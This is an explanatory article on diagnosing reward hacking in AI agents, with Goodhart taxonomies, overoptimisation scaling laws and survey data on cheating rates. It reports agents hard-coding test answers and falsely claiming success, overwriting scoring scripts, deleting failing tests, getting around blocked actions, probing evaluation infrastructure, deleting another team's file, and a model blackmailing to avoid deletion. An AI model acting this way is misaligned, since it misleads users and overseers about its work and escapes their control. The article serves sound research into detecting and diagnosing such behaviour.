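# Finding out why a model hacked its reward: diagnosis from logs, transcripts and model internals

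## What is a reward hacking incident, and what has to be explained after one?

An AI system hacks its reward when it scores highly on the measure its designers train or test it with but fails to do what they wanted. Researchers also call this specification gaming. Simple game-playing systems have long done it. For example, a boat-racing agent circled to collect points and never finished the course. Reward hacking now also occurs regularly in language models that write code and operate computers.

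In a hypothetical incident, a programmer has a function that counts the working days between two dates but makes mistakes around public holidays. The programmer asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, to fix it. The function comes with five tests, each of which checks its answer for one pair of dates. The agent runs the tests and three fail. It edits the holiday logic, and two still fail. It then opens the test file, reads the dates and correct answers, and rewrites the function to return the listed answer for each of those five pairs and zero for any other pair. All five tests pass, and the agent reports that the function now works.

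The true objective was a function that counts working days correctly, which is what the programmer wanted. The agent's score depended only on whether five tests passed. That score is the proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the true objective. The grader is whatever computes the proxy reward. Here it is a test suite, but in other settings it can be a second language model acting as judge, or a reward model, which is a network trained on human judgements to predict which outputs people would prefer.

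Agents of this kind learn many of their skills through reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, the grader scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The trained model, viewed as a rule for choosing actions or text, is called a policy. Optimisation pressure is how strongly this process has favoured high scores. Developers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and can later compare early and late ones.

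The run also leaves evidence. The transcript records the instructions, the model's written reasoning, its actions and their results. The reasoning, which a language model writes before it acts or answers, is called the chain of thought. Activations are the numbers the network computes internally as it processes each word. Anyone with the model's weights can recompute them by feeding the transcript back in, but outside investigators usually lack the weights and sometimes the full chain of thought.

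Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the field, put the mismatch between proxy and objective into symbols. For a task x and an output y, let r⋆(x, y) be the value of the output under the true objective and r̃(x, y) its proxy reward. The proxy gap is

Δ(x, y) = r⋆(x, y) − r̃(x, y).

Suppose both quantities run from 0 to 1. An honest repair of the working-days function has r⋆ = 1 and r̃ = 1, so the gap is zero. The lookup table has r⋆ close to 0 and r̃ = 1, so the gap is close to −1. Both repairs get the same score, so the reward doesn't favour the honest one, and if the lookup table is easier to find, training will tend to settle on it. Almost every practical reward has gaps like this for some outputs. The survey defines reward hacking as optimisation systematically shifting probability towards outputs that maximise r̃ while degrading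 r⋆.

### Detecting a hack and diagnosing it

Detecting the cheating is fairly easy in this case. The programmer can try a sixth pair of dates or read the code. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) presents agents with the same temptation by giving them programming problems that they can solve properly or get around by hard-coding the expected answers or editing the test files. The researchers looked for hacks with tests hidden from the agent, a language model that judged the agent's work, and a check for edits to the test files, and compared all three with human review. The language model was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and adding the hidden tests improved detection little.

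Even a perfect detector of reward hacking would not explain why the agent did it. In *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson imagine a laboratory that catches its coding agent putting a bug into the code that monitors the agent. This looks like scheming, meaning the model covertly works against its developers. But language models often do odd things, and the agent may have been confused or made a mistake. The laboratory has to respond either way, and the right response is very different for a confused model than for a scheming one.

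Published descriptions of reward hacking differ in how much they diagnose the cause. METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models had exploited bugs in its scoring code. Because the models disavowed cheating when asked, METR ruled out the possibility that they had misunderstood what users wanted, and concluded that they seemed misaligned with the users' goals. Britain's AI Security Institute is more cautious. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts any out-of-scope or forbidden shortcut as cheating, without necessarily implying deceptive intent, and notes that models often described such actions as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules. This caution seems right, because a model that condemns cheating in a later conversation shows that it can classify the behaviour,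 but not whether that classification played any part in the original run.

Diagnosis involves three questions, and each draws on different evidence.

An investigator can often find out what was wrong with the reward by examining the grader alone. In the working-days case, the agent could read the answers, and no test used dates outside the visible five. Both flaws would have existed even if the agent had behaved perfectly.

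*What led the model to act as it did in this run?* The flawed grader alone can't explain it, because some agents given the same grader will repair the function honestly. So the investigator looks for a cause in the situation or in the model's reasoning, such as earlier failed attempts, an instruction that stressed passing the tests, or a belief that the five answers were the whole specification. Circumstances can matter a great deal. In one of AISI's evaluations, a configuration error had made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation infrastructure. The motive that first comes to mind can also be wrong or incomplete. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recounts an experiment by Hopman and colleagues in which a model resorted to blackmail when faced with deletion. This looks like self-preservation, but the blackmail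 rate fell from 86% to 18% when the experimenters removed one instruction, which told the model to consider what its situation implied for its goals.

*What in training produced the tendency?* A run can show that a model was disposed to take the shortcut, but not where that disposition came from. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that training models to reason with reinforcement learning substantially raises the rate at which they game specifications. A tendency learned on some tasks can also spread to others. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained a model on examples of hacking that did minor harm, and its rate of successful hacking on tasks with serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. The tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, so ordinary training may not produce an increase of that size.

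The question about the particular run is probably the hardest, because there is no known correct answer to check against. *Model Incrimination*, a study of how to establish a model's motives, therefore relies on independent experiments that converge on the same answer. Using this method, it concluded that reward hacking is strategic in frontier models, the most capable of their time, but not in weaker ones. If so, two agents could write the same lookup table for different reasons.

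### Why the repair depends on the cause

Suppose the agent's developers want to prevent another case like the working-days function. They might find an extremal failure, in which test results were a good guide to the quality of the code the model wrote early in training, but long optimisation pushed it towards code, such as lookup tables, for which they were not. The developers can then optimise less, by going back to an earlier checkpoint or penalising the model for drifting far from its starting point. Or they can make the reward valid for a wider range of code, for instance by testing every attempt on fresh random dates.

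In a variant of this case, the grader is a reward model that reads only the agent's closing report. Human raters had liked confident reports with every item ticked off, so the reward model learned to score such reports highly. Good programmers may well write reports like that, but the report does not make the code work. A causal failure occurs when a proxy rewards a feature that accompanies success without producing it. Less optimisation would weaken the habit, but the reward model would still favour the wrong feature, so the developers need to measure a different one, such as the function's output. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) recounts a harmless example from OpenAI, in which a reward model intended to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" persona gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and other creatures, and several models began mentioning them excessively.

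The remaining possibility is deliberate exploitation, in which the model knew that the programmer wanted a working function and wrote the table anyway to get the pass. Hiding the test file would then block one way of cheating, but the model would look for others. Rogero reports that when the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, their agents tried to get round the block with other commands. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found that explicit prohibitions made cheating on security tasks much rarer but also shifted some of it from web searches to probing the test infrastructure. Switching methods is only weak evidence of deliberate exploitation, because a policy that had merely learned to try whatever might raise the score would also switch. But if other evidence suggests that the model knew what the programmer wanted, developers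 need to change what training reinforces and add independent oversight of the agent's actions, as well as fixing the grader.

These explanations can be true at the same time. A model can deliberately exploit its grader only if the grader has a flaw, so finding the flaw shows what was wrong with the reward but not what the model knew.

### How often current models do it

The most recent broad measurement is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched at the start of December 2026 by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The share varies very widely between models. The table combines the tracker's figures with others from the same test, reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

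| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little, because the confidence intervals are wide. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, according to Faisal. The test's definition of cheating is also broad. It covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free space in a shared build cache deleted a large file that another team was still using. That counts as a hack whether the agent didn't care about the other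 team or hadn't noticed that the file was in use.

Many models have higher cheating rates on security tasks. Kouremetis ran 22 models on 23 such tasks and audited every run. With no instruction against cheating, 37.1% of passes involved it, and every model but one cheated. The average pass rate was 41.5%, or 26.1% counting only honest passes. An earlier audit by the US standards agency had found cheating in 0.3% of logs from the same benchmark, but that is a share of all logs rather than of passes, so the two figures are not directly comparable. AISI also used security tasks and found that every model it examined attempted to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases.

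Rates appear lower in everyday use, although the available study measured something broader than reward hacking. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions. In a public collection, 1.8% of sessions contained severe overselling of success and 1.9% contained severe evasion of monitoring or review. In Transluce's own traffic, the figures were 0.1% and zero. One agent deleted a failing test it had not managed to convert, then announced that it had converted the integration tests.

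It is unclear whether more capable models hack more. AISI saw no clear trend, and the studies that Rogero collects have conflicting results. Task difficulty seems to have a more consistent effect. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or inferring an answer from nearby metadata. Rogero notes that some models that did not hack the standard tasks did hack harder variants. A low hacking rate on tasks a model can solve honestly is therefore a poor predictor of how it will behave when it can't solve a task honestly.

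## What are the candidate causes, and what would each predict?

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed the law in 1975, after several central banks had tried to control inflation by targeting monetary measures that had a stable relationship with inflation. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) recounts that in most cases the relationship broke down once the measure became a target. Reinforcement learning makes a measure into a target from the start, so it runs into the same problem.

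A measure can fail as a target for several reasons, and they call for different repairs. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which expands a 2017 post by Garrabrant, distinguishes four variants. In their model, a regulator cares about a goal but can observe only a proxy, so the regulator keeps only the cases whose proxy value is above some threshold. In AI training, the regulator is the developer and the cases are a model's outputs or whole policies.

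In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus random error. Cases with very high scores tend to have both a high true value and a positive error, so their true value is usually lower than their score. A plainer name for this is selection on noise.

In the extremal variant, the relationship between proxy and goal breaks down under selection for one of two reasons. It may have been a simplification that fitted only the ordinary range, as a straight line can fit a short stretch of a curve. Or the world may work differently past some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

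In the causal variant, someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal. For example, a teacher who changes pupils' grades raises the measure of learning without teaching them anything.

In the adversarial variant, an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's causes the failure. In the standard example, which may be apocryphal, British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

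The names "extremal failure" and "causal failure" come from this scheme. Deliberate exploitation is narrower than the adversarial variant because it requires the model to know that its action violates the intended task.

### One log entry with four explanations

Suppose a language model answers questions and a grader scores the answers. The log contains an answer with a proxy score of V = 15. An expert reads the answer and judges its true value to be U = 5 on the same scale.

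In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic checker accepts or rejects each answer. They proved that the training record, even with every gradient included, has the same statistical distribution whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong. The investigator therefore needs outside information about correctness, here from the expert, to find the ten-point gap. Further information is needed to explain the gap, because at least four different histories lead to the same two numbers.

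The answer may simply have been lucky. Let V = U + e, where e is random error. Both U and e follow normal distributions with mean zero, and the variance of the error is twice that of the true value. The expected true value of an answer that scored 15 is then

E[U | V = 15] = 15 × Var(U) / (Var(U) + Var(e)) = 15 × 1/3 = 5.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) derives the general formula and interprets it as optimisation power being split between the true value and the noise in proportion to their variances. If U has a standard deviation of 5, then V has one of about 8.7, and a score of 15 is roughly what the best of fifteen ordinary answers would get. The overestimate arises because somebody picked the top answer and treated its score as its true value, not because anything went wrong with the model.

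In the extremal case, the grader rewards length. Let L be the length of the answer, and let the grader's score be V = L. Up to L = 10, longer answers are better, and their true value is U = L. Beyond that, each extra unit tires the reader and lowers the value by as much as an earlier unit raised it, so U = 20 − L. The grader learned from answers no longer than 10, where V and U are equal. Training has pushed the model to L = 15, where V = 15 and U = 5.

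Length can also produce the same entry through causal failure. Suppose an answer's value depends only on how informative it is, and this one contains five units of information, so U = 5. People with more to say usually write more, so longer answers in the grader's training data tended to be more informative, and the grader again learned V = L. The model pads the answer to L = 15. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses answer length to illustrate both extremal and causal failure, so an investigator who finds that the grader gives longer answers higher scores still doesn't know which failure occurred.

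In the last story, the grader is sound and would have scored the answer at 5. But the agent has write access to the scoring script and has edited it to replace every computed score with 15.

### Why selection on noise has to go first

Noise can make almost any other explanation look right. Suppose the answer deserved about 5 but scored 15 by luck. An investigator who suspects padding trims the answer and has it scored again. The new score has a new error, which is zero on average, so the score drops to about 5, and the padding seems to have earned the other ten points. Changing a comma or moving the grader to another machine would have produced the same drop.

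To control for this, investigators can also rescore the unchanged answer. One new score is not enough in this example, because the error has a standard deviation of about 7. Averaging fifty new scores reduces that to about 1. If the average stays near 15, luck wasn't the explanation.

Noise is also always present to some degree. Manheim and Garrabrant call it the most fundamental of the variants because any inexact metric produces it. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that it isn't an instance of Goodhart's law. A tall basketball player is a better bet than a short one even though the tallest is rarely the best, so using height for selection has not made it a worse measure. This view seems right for diagnosis. Selection on noise produces the gap between metric and goal that one should expect when nothing has gone wrong, and the other explanations have to account for any gap beyond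 that.

Getting a fresh error can be difficult. A test suite whose results depend on timing produces a new error on every run, but a reward model's errors are fixed quirks of its training, so it typically gives the same text the same score. The investigator then needs a second reward model trained on different human judgements, and the two may share many of their mistakes.

Assuming a normal distribution can also understate the harm that noise does. With normal errors, as in the example, the expected true value keeps rising with the score, though more slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this benign in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They contrast it with a case in which the error has a heavy tail, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not negligible, and the largest errors tend to occur where the true value is low. In that case, as the threshold m on the proxy rises,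 the expected true value shrinks towards zero in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b means a thinner tail. With b = 3, doubling the threshold cuts the expected true value to a quarter. So a true value that falls as the score rises doesn't by itself rule out error as the cause.

### What separates the explanations

The four explanations predict different results once the investigator can intervene. Rescoring the unchanged answer with the grader left in place can expose only luck, because a grader that rewards length will still count 15 units of length, and the edited script will still write 15.

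Reducing the optimisation pressure also helps distinguish the causes, because the true value changes differently under each. Suppose the developers go back to earlier checkpoints, or choose the best of fewer answers, until the score falls to 10. If the gap came from noise, the expected true value also falls, to 10/3 or about 3.3. Under extremal failure, the answer shrinks to L = 10 and its true value doubles to 10. Under causal failure, the model only pads less, and the true value stays at 5. Real curves of true value against score are harder to interpret, partly because causal failure can look much like noise.

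In a given run the agent either has edited the script or hasn't, so the overwritten score has no intermediate values. At a checkpoint from before the exploit appeared, both numbers would be 5. Averaging across runs can hide this. If the agent edits the script in half of its runs, the mean score is 10, and if that proportion changed gradually, the mean would follow a smooth curve.

Trimming the answer to L = 10 without removing information changes only the suspect feature. In the extremal and causal stories, this gives the same results as lowering the pressure, because length is the only thing training has changed in this example. Real training changes many features at once, and only an edit can isolate one of them. An edit can also distinguish the two stories on answers in the ordinary range. If an answer with L = 5 is extended to 8, the grader's score rises to 8 in both stories. The true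 value also rises in the extremal story, where length helps until it reaches 10, but not in the causal story, where length never helps.

Finally, the investigator can run the scoring on a machine the agent can't reach. The overwritten score then drops to 5, while the graders that reward length still return 15. A lucky score would also drop, because moving the grader means scoring again, so the investigator can repeat the scoring where it originally ran to tell luck from tampering.

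| Test | Selection on noise (averages) | Extremal failure | Causal failure | Overwritten score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score the unchanged answer again, same grader, same place | V = 5, U = 5 | V = 15, U = 5 | V = 15, U = 5 | V = 15, U = 5 |
| Reduce optimisation pressure until V = 10 | U = 3.3 | U = 10 | U = 5 | No halfway point: V = 15 with the exploit, 5 without |
| Trim the answer to L = 10, keeping its information | V = 5, U = 5 | V = 10, U = 10 | V = 10, U = 5 | V = 15, U = 5 |
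| Move the grader out of the agent's reach | V = 5, U = 5 | V = 15, U = 5 | V = 15, U = 5 | V = 5, U = 5 |

Reducing the pressure and trimming the answer each give a different result for every cause, while the other two tests can't distinguish some of the causes. In a real case the investigator would not know the exact numbers in advance, but the directions of change should be the same when one cause dominates. The direction of change after trimming can't distinguish luck from padding, since in both cases the score falls and the true value doesn't change, so the investigator still has to score the original answer again. It is less certain how much pressure it takes for each failure to appear. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) suggests a rough order as optimisation increases: noise, then causal failures, then extremal ones, then adversarial ones. If this order is right, reducing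 the pressure may remove a dramatic failure but leave a milder one in place.

### Does a trained policy count as an adversary?

The table's last column is headed "overwritten score" rather than "deliberate exploitation" because its tests can establish that the agent's edit produced the 15, but not that the agent knew it was cheating.

Manheim and Garrabrant's distinction between causal and adversarial failure is hard to apply to a trained policy. In their example, a teacher changes the grades. If the teacher is also the regulator, they count this as metric manipulation, a form of causal failure. If the teacher is a separate agent responding to the regulator's incentives, they count it as a cobra effect, which belongs to the adversarial variant. It is easy to tell which applies to a human teacher, but whether a trained policy involves an agent with its own aims is part of what the investigator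 is trying to find out.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* makes a related complaint, that the adversarial variant is defined by agents and the others by statistics. Manheim replied below the post that failures involving several agents are single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. On this view, an adversary can break a proxy only by finding and using one of the other three variants. That seems essentially correct, and it is why finding the flaw in a grader doesn't show what the model knew.

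An exploit can arise without anyone intending it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a policy as a collection of cognitive patterns, meaning computations that influence its actions, which gain or lose influence according to the rewards that follow. One pattern might be "when expected answers are in view, copy them", and training strengthens it if copying scores well. The policy doesn't need to represent the tests as a proxy for something else the programmer wanted.

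Moya and colleagues' mathematics makes this precise. They divide a model's responses into correct ones (G), hacks that the checker wrongly accepts (H), and rejected ones (N). For each group, let s be the gradient of its log probability, which is the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters to make that group more likely. Let q be the share of hacks among accepted responses. When all three groups have some probability, that share grows exactly when

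(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The left-hand term is positive when the adjustments that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct responses, so the model learns the hack as it learns the task. The term can also be negative, which counteracts the growth of hacks. The right-hand term is never negative, and for given gradients it increases with q, so hacks that are already common tend to become more common. Suppose the checker accepts 50% of responses at first and 70% later, while hacks go from 10% to 50% of the accepted responses. The reward has risen, but correct responses have fallen from 45% to 35% of all responses.

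The inequality does not include what the model knows, so a model that understood the checker perfectly and set out to fool it would satisfy it too. The proof shows that hacks can spread without deliberate exploitation, but not that they usually do, because it assumes an idealised, continuous form of training and a fixed checker that never rejects a correct response.

Training may well produce such a model. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a sufficiently rich space of possibilities is bound to contain some that implement adversarial strategies. *The behavioral selection model* describes three kinds of motivation that would all earn the highest reward from a flawed grader. A fitness-seeker pursues reward, or something close to it, for its own sake. A schemer pursues it as a means to some long-term goal. A kludge is a bundle of narrower drives and habits that happen to add up to high reward.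 As *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out, all three would hack when possible during training but would behave differently in deployment. A capable reward-seeker would look for new routes to reward, whereas a kludge is unlikely to generalise to strategies far from anything in its training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* classes hardcoding the answers to faulty tests as a rote pattern rather than as fitness-seeking.

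These accounts suggest another test for the overwritten score, which is to rename and move the scoring script. An agent with a narrow habit would edit the old location, to no effect, while one that understood the edit's purpose would look for the new location. As with the Qwen agents' workarounds, finding it would be only weak evidence of deliberate exploitation, because a broad trained habit could produce the same behavior. Evidence that the model knew it was exploiting the scoring has to come from elsewhere, such as its reasoning.

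Ambiguous instructions can also make an honest mistake look like deliberate cheating. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), agents had to write code according to a specification, and the instructions added that the work would be accepted when all tests passed. One test contradicted the specification. Five of the seven models cheated, in 88% of episodes overall. When the experimenters added a sentence stating which requirement took priority, no model cheated or edited the test file in 280 episodes. In all but one, the agent left the contradictory test failing and reported the conflict. Some of the models may have misjudged what the user wanted, and others may have knowingly exploited the loose wording, so an edited test file is not sufficient evidence of deliberate exploitation.

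*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) treats reward hacking as a property of the evaluator, not of the agents. That is a sensible way to describe the flaw, but it doesn't explain why the two Claude models in the same experiment followed the specification without the extra sentence. Knowing that nobody told a model to cheat also does little to identify the cause. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes models that exploit gaps in regulations without being told to, because doing so maximises their reward, and that description fits both a trained habit and a plan.

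### Several causes in one incident

Victoria Krakovna, who maintains a large collection of specification gaming cases, has proposed a way of identifying where in the design process each variant arises. In her scheme, an error can enter at each step between four successive versions of the objective: what the designers ideally want, the best approximation their chosen formalism allows, the reward they specify, and the code that implements it.

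| Where the gap opens | Variant | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Between the ideal and the best available approximation | Regressional | A type of reward function too simple to express everything the designers want |
| Between that approximation and the specified reward | Extremal | A racing boat circles for points; a robot breaks a vase that its reward ignores |
| Between the specified reward and its implementation | Causal | An agent meant to deliver diamonds alters its reward function to pay for rocks |

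Krakovna could not match the adversarial variant to a single step, because an adversary can exploit a gap at any of them. The mapping also classes reward tampering as a causal failure. Demski and Garrabrant are less sure, and consider that it might be causal, extremal or something else. It could be extremal because only very high-scoring actions tamper with the reward.

Other classifications group the causes differently. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, traces every failure to a mistaken belief about which things affect which, the form of the effect, or the random part. These correspond loosely to causal failure, extremal failure and noise, and adversaries appear only as one reason a once-correct belief may be out of date. Wang and colleagues sort hacks by what the model exploits, from surface features of the text to the tools and tests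 around the model. This helps in finding the weak point, but their category for hacks on the evaluator includes the idea that the policy recognises the evaluator as something it can manipulate, which an investigator would have to demonstrate.

Several causes can also contribute to a single score. In the earlier example, where V = 15 and U = 5, suppose padding added 4 points and a lucky error added 3, so the script computed 12, which the agent then overwrote with 15. Rescoring the answer in the same environment returns 15 every time, which seems to rule out luck. Rescoring it many times with a grader the agent can't reach gives an average of 9. The investigator might attribute the whole six-point drop to the edit, although the edit added only three points. The other three came from luck, and only a log that preserved the original 12 would show this. Trimming the padding brings the score down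 to 5.

The contributions add up here because the example makes them independent. In a real run, the agent might have edited the script only because padding had failed to raise the score far enough. In that case, a grader that ignored length would have changed the agent's behaviour as well as its score, and the investigator would have to rerun the agent to find out how.

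## How can one tell that optimisation went beyond the range where the reward worked?

The main test compares the proxy reward with a measure of the true objective that played no part in training. Investigators take both measurements of the same system at several levels of optimisation pressure, for example at successive checkpoints, and plot them. If optimisation has gone too far, which researchers call overoptimisation, the two curves rise together at first, and then the proxy keeps rising while the independent measure falls.

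Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, ran the test on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model. They trained it to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o mini judging each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria such as "well-organized". Every 20 training steps, they tested the model on a separate medical benchmark and had both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the answers. The stronger judge cost about twenty times as much, and training never used its grades. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell more steeply, from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600.

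A fall in one judge's score while the other's rises is better evidence of over-optimisation than a gap between their scores. A lenient judge and a strict one will score almost any answer differently, but a constant difference can't make one curve fall while the other rises. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows that if the proxy is R + c, where R is the true reward and c is a constant, it ranks all answers exactly as R does, so selecting by it does no systematic harm.

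The curves can't rule out that the stronger judge's errors changed as the model's style changed. If that judge gave bulleted summaries lower scores, for example, the model's score could fall even though its answers were no worse. Yang and colleagues therefore also looked at which criteria the training judge had wrongly marked as satisfied, and at how the answers had changed. Both pointed to template-like shortcuts. When the researchers left out a random half of the criteria at each step, so that no shortcut was rewarded every time, the fall on science questions shrank from 21.5 points to 16.4.

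The choice of independent measure can matter a great deal on open-ended tasks. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, compared two learned judges from different model families, either of which could have served as the independent measure. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. When judges disagree this much, one judge's scores could fall while the other's rise. Checking answers against a known solution avoids this problem, but few tasks allow it.

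### Measuring pressure as distance from the starting model

Training steps are a poor unit of optimisation pressure, because one step can change a model a lot or hardly at all. Researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model:

D_KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) ).

The sum is over all possible outputs y, and π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities that the trained and starting models give to y. The divergence is zero if the models are identical, and it grows as the trained model puts more probability on outputs that the starting model rarely produced. Suppose the starting model pads 1% of its answers, the trained model pads half, and nothing else differs. The KL divergence is then 0.5 log(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.99), or about 1.6.

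Optimisation can happen without training. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The KL divergence of this procedure is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 for the best of 1,000 answers and 10 for the best of 60,000.

The classic overoptimisation curves come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published in 2022. They needed far more human judgements than they could afford, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used the labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

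Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score R, set to zero for the starting model, closely followed these formulas:

- best-of-n selection: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score climbs at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation reduces the gain. For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.1, the score is 1.6 at d = 2 and peaks at 2.5 when d = α/(2β) = 5. It falls back to 1.6 at d = 8, and at d = 10 the selected answers are no better than the starting model's. These values are illustrative, since reaching d = 5 would mean choosing the best of about 200 billion answers, and the best-of-n experiments stopped at a d of about 3.2. In reinforcement learning the peak comes at d = e^(α/β − 1), or about 2.7 if α = 1 and β = 0.5.

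The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy reward models had smaller values of β, and more training data for the proxy also reduced overoptimisation. Wang and colleagues report similar declines in later methods that train directly on human preferences without a separate reward model. They also describe reward models that reason before they score, which do better on validation tasks but often lose that advantage once a policy is optimised against them.

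An investigator can use KL divergence to compare optimisation pressure across checkpoints from one training method, but not across different methods. Reinforcement learning produced a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, and a model can also drift in ways unrelated to the reward.

### What heavy-tailed errors do to the curve

A downturn doesn't rule out selection on noise, because heavy-tailed errors can cause one too, even when they are independent of the true value.

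El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied a measure that equals the goal plus an independent error. They kept only the cases with the highest measured values and asked whether the measure still correlated with the goal among them. With normally distributed errors, the correlation falls towards zero extremely slowly. In an example with a bounded goal and exponential errors, the goal stops improving. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation turns negative, and pushing the measure higher does harm.

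Heavy-tailed errors can make a measure fail much sooner than normal errors do. Suppose the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99 across all cases. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough formulas, the measure stays useful under normal errors until one selects more narrowly than the top two cases in 100 billion. With heavy-tailed errors, problems can start at the top 14%. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the assumption that error and goal are independent, and found that normal errors stay benign as long as the goal varies more than the error.

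Heavy tails can also make KL divergence misleading. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy earns an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. For example, suppose the starting model's chance of a reward above t is 1/t², and a policy copies that model except that one answer in 1,000 has a reward above 10,000. This adds at least 10 to the average reward, for a KL divergence of about 0.01. If instead one answer in 100,000 has a reward above a million, the gain is still at least 10, but the divergence is only about 0.00015. Nearly all the answers are the same as before, so the true value can stay where it was. On a plot against KL divergence, the proxy would then rise steeply near the starting point, while the true measure would stay flat rather than rise and then fall.

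Learned reward models probably don't behave this way at present. The two that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed, although one gave ambiguous results on random text. They also searched for strings with extreme rewards. A model that produced the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have raised its average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. Light-tailed rewards suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. Their reassuring theorems also assume that error and true value are independent, which seems to be false in practice.

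### Abrupt shifts

Extrapolating from a few early points is risky, even though the fitted curves are smooth. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four simulated environments with a total of nine flawed proxies. Five of the proxies led to a lower true reward, and with four of those the drop came suddenly as the agent's network grew.

In one environment, the agent controls a car that has to merge onto a busy highway. The designers want short journeys, but the proxy reward is the average speed of the traffic. Agents with smaller networks merge, which slows the other cars slightly, but agents with larger networks stop the car on the ramp. The many cars on the highway then keep their speed, so the average rises even though the stopped car makes no progress. Nobody could have predicted this change by extrapolating from the smaller networks.

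The proxy was just as flawed for the small networks, but they hadn't learned to exploit it. A model can also start exploiting a proxy partway through a single run, so investigators need closely spaced checkpoints and should read some outputs from before and after any drop in true reward. Pan and colleagues also found that longer training, more precise actions and better observations tended to lower the true reward in the environments where they tested them.

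Policy size made less difference in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where a policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion. However, they compared only two sizes. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy actively, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

### Reducing the pressure and checking the outputs

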